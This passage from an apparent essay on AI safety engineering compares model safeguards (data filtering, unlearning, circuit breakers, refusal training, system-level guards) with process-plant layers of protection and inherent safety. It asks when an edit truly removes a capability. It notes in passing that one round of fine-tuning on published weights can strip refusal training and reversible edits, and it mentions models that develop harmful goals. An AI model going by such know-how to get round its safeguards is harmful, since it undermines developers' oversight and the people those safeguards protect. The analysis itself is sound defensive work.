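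Counting the failure modes that safeguards share also doesn't measure how correlated their failures are, because one common condition can cause more joint failures than five rare ones. And Dung and Mai write about models that develop harmful goals, whereas most evidence about edits concerns people who misuse a model. But their main point, that a mediocre safeguard that fails for unusual reasons can be worth more than a better one that fails whenever the others do, applies to both problems.

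### Where researchers and developers put data and weights

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that AI developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment depends on context, since the same answer may suit a classroom and be illegal elsewhere. Capability control means setting hard limits that apply in every context. Siddiqui and colleagues divide its methods into three layers: controlling the training data, changing the weights or representations, and guarding the finished system.

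They use "layer" more broadly than process engineers do. Data filtering is their first layer, but by the engineers' tests it is closer to inherent safety, because it reduces what the model stores. Their distinction between suppressing a capability and removing it is closer to the one engineers make, and it doesn't follow the boundaries between the three layers. They say that refusal training and RLHF mainly suppress capabilities, and that steering a model's activity while it runs can only suppress them. Data filtering and unlearning are generally meant to remove capabilities, though Siddiqui and colleagues note that unlearned knowledge can re-emerge. They list both RMU and circuit breakers under unlearning, which is a generous label for circuit breakers, since Zou and colleagues did not claim to erase facts.

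Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that no single layer is enough. They consider controlling the training data the most robust defence for open-weight models, and prefer system-level guards for cases where a model derives something harmful from harmless facts.

They also argue that some system-level controls can offer firmer guarantees than any change to data or weights. For example, software can block a model from using a banking tool whenever the model's instructions come from an untrusted source, regardless of what the model has learned. Process engineers would call this an active layer and rank it below an inherent change. But if sources are labeled correctly, the rule may be more dependable than an edit whose effect nobody can fully verify.

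Leading developers also describe their safeguards as layers. Dung and Mai report that Google DeepMind appeals to defence in depth (several redundant protections) in its 2025 approach to misuse, and that OpenAI lists it as a core principle. The phrase describes how safeguards combine, so a developer can endorse it without deciding whether a particular edit removes a hazard or guards against it. Moonshot came closer to that distinction, which engineers draw, when it cut material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

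### Does the label matter?

Kazarians and Busby explain that when a team judges how severe an accident could be, it commonly assumes that none of the existing safeguards work. Adding a layer therefore makes an accident less frequent but leaves its severity the same. An inherently safer design can lower the severity, which changes how many layers the plant needs.

In the earlier example, the plant needed both an alarm response and a relief valve because the accident could kill someone. Suppose a redesign reduces the worst outcome to a permanent injury. Kazarians and Busby's example target for that is 0.001 a year, and the relief valve meets it alone, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The company could then stop relying on the alarm. But if the redesign had only hidden the danger, the company would have given up a safeguard it still needed.

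A developer who says that an edit has removed a capability can reason the same way, and may drop an output filter, stop monitoring accounts or publish the weights. The label also affects what the developer can argue in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the capability is gone, the developer can argue that the model couldn't give dangerous help even if every safeguard failed. If the edit is a layer, the developer has to show that the safeguards together will withstand the people likely to attack them, and keep showing this as attacks improve.

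The case against debating the label starts from CCPS's view that plants will always need protective layers and that no clear boundary separates inherent safety from other strategies. If a developer will keep its filters and monitoring anyway, what to call the edit may not matter much. Merging an edit into the weights also fits CCPS's point that the principles of inherent safety can make protective layers more reliable.

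A good layer can also do more than a small inherent improvement. RR reduced successful attacks on Llama-3 by about nine-tenths, while Moonshot's cuts lowered Kimi's hacking score by about a tenth. The two figures measure different things, but a company that only serves its model through its own website could reasonably prefer a result like RR's. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that making a capability harder to reach is worthwhile even when nobody can remove it completely, because most attackers have limited resources.

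Both arguments are right, but about different decisions. For a hosted model, the label matters little as long as the developer tests the safeguards together and doesn't drop any of them because of the edit. The label matters a great deal when the developer is deciding whether to publish the weights. Published weights come without the developer's filters and monitoring, and one round of fine-tuning can remove both refusal training and a reversible edit, so the model could lose all four layers within a week.
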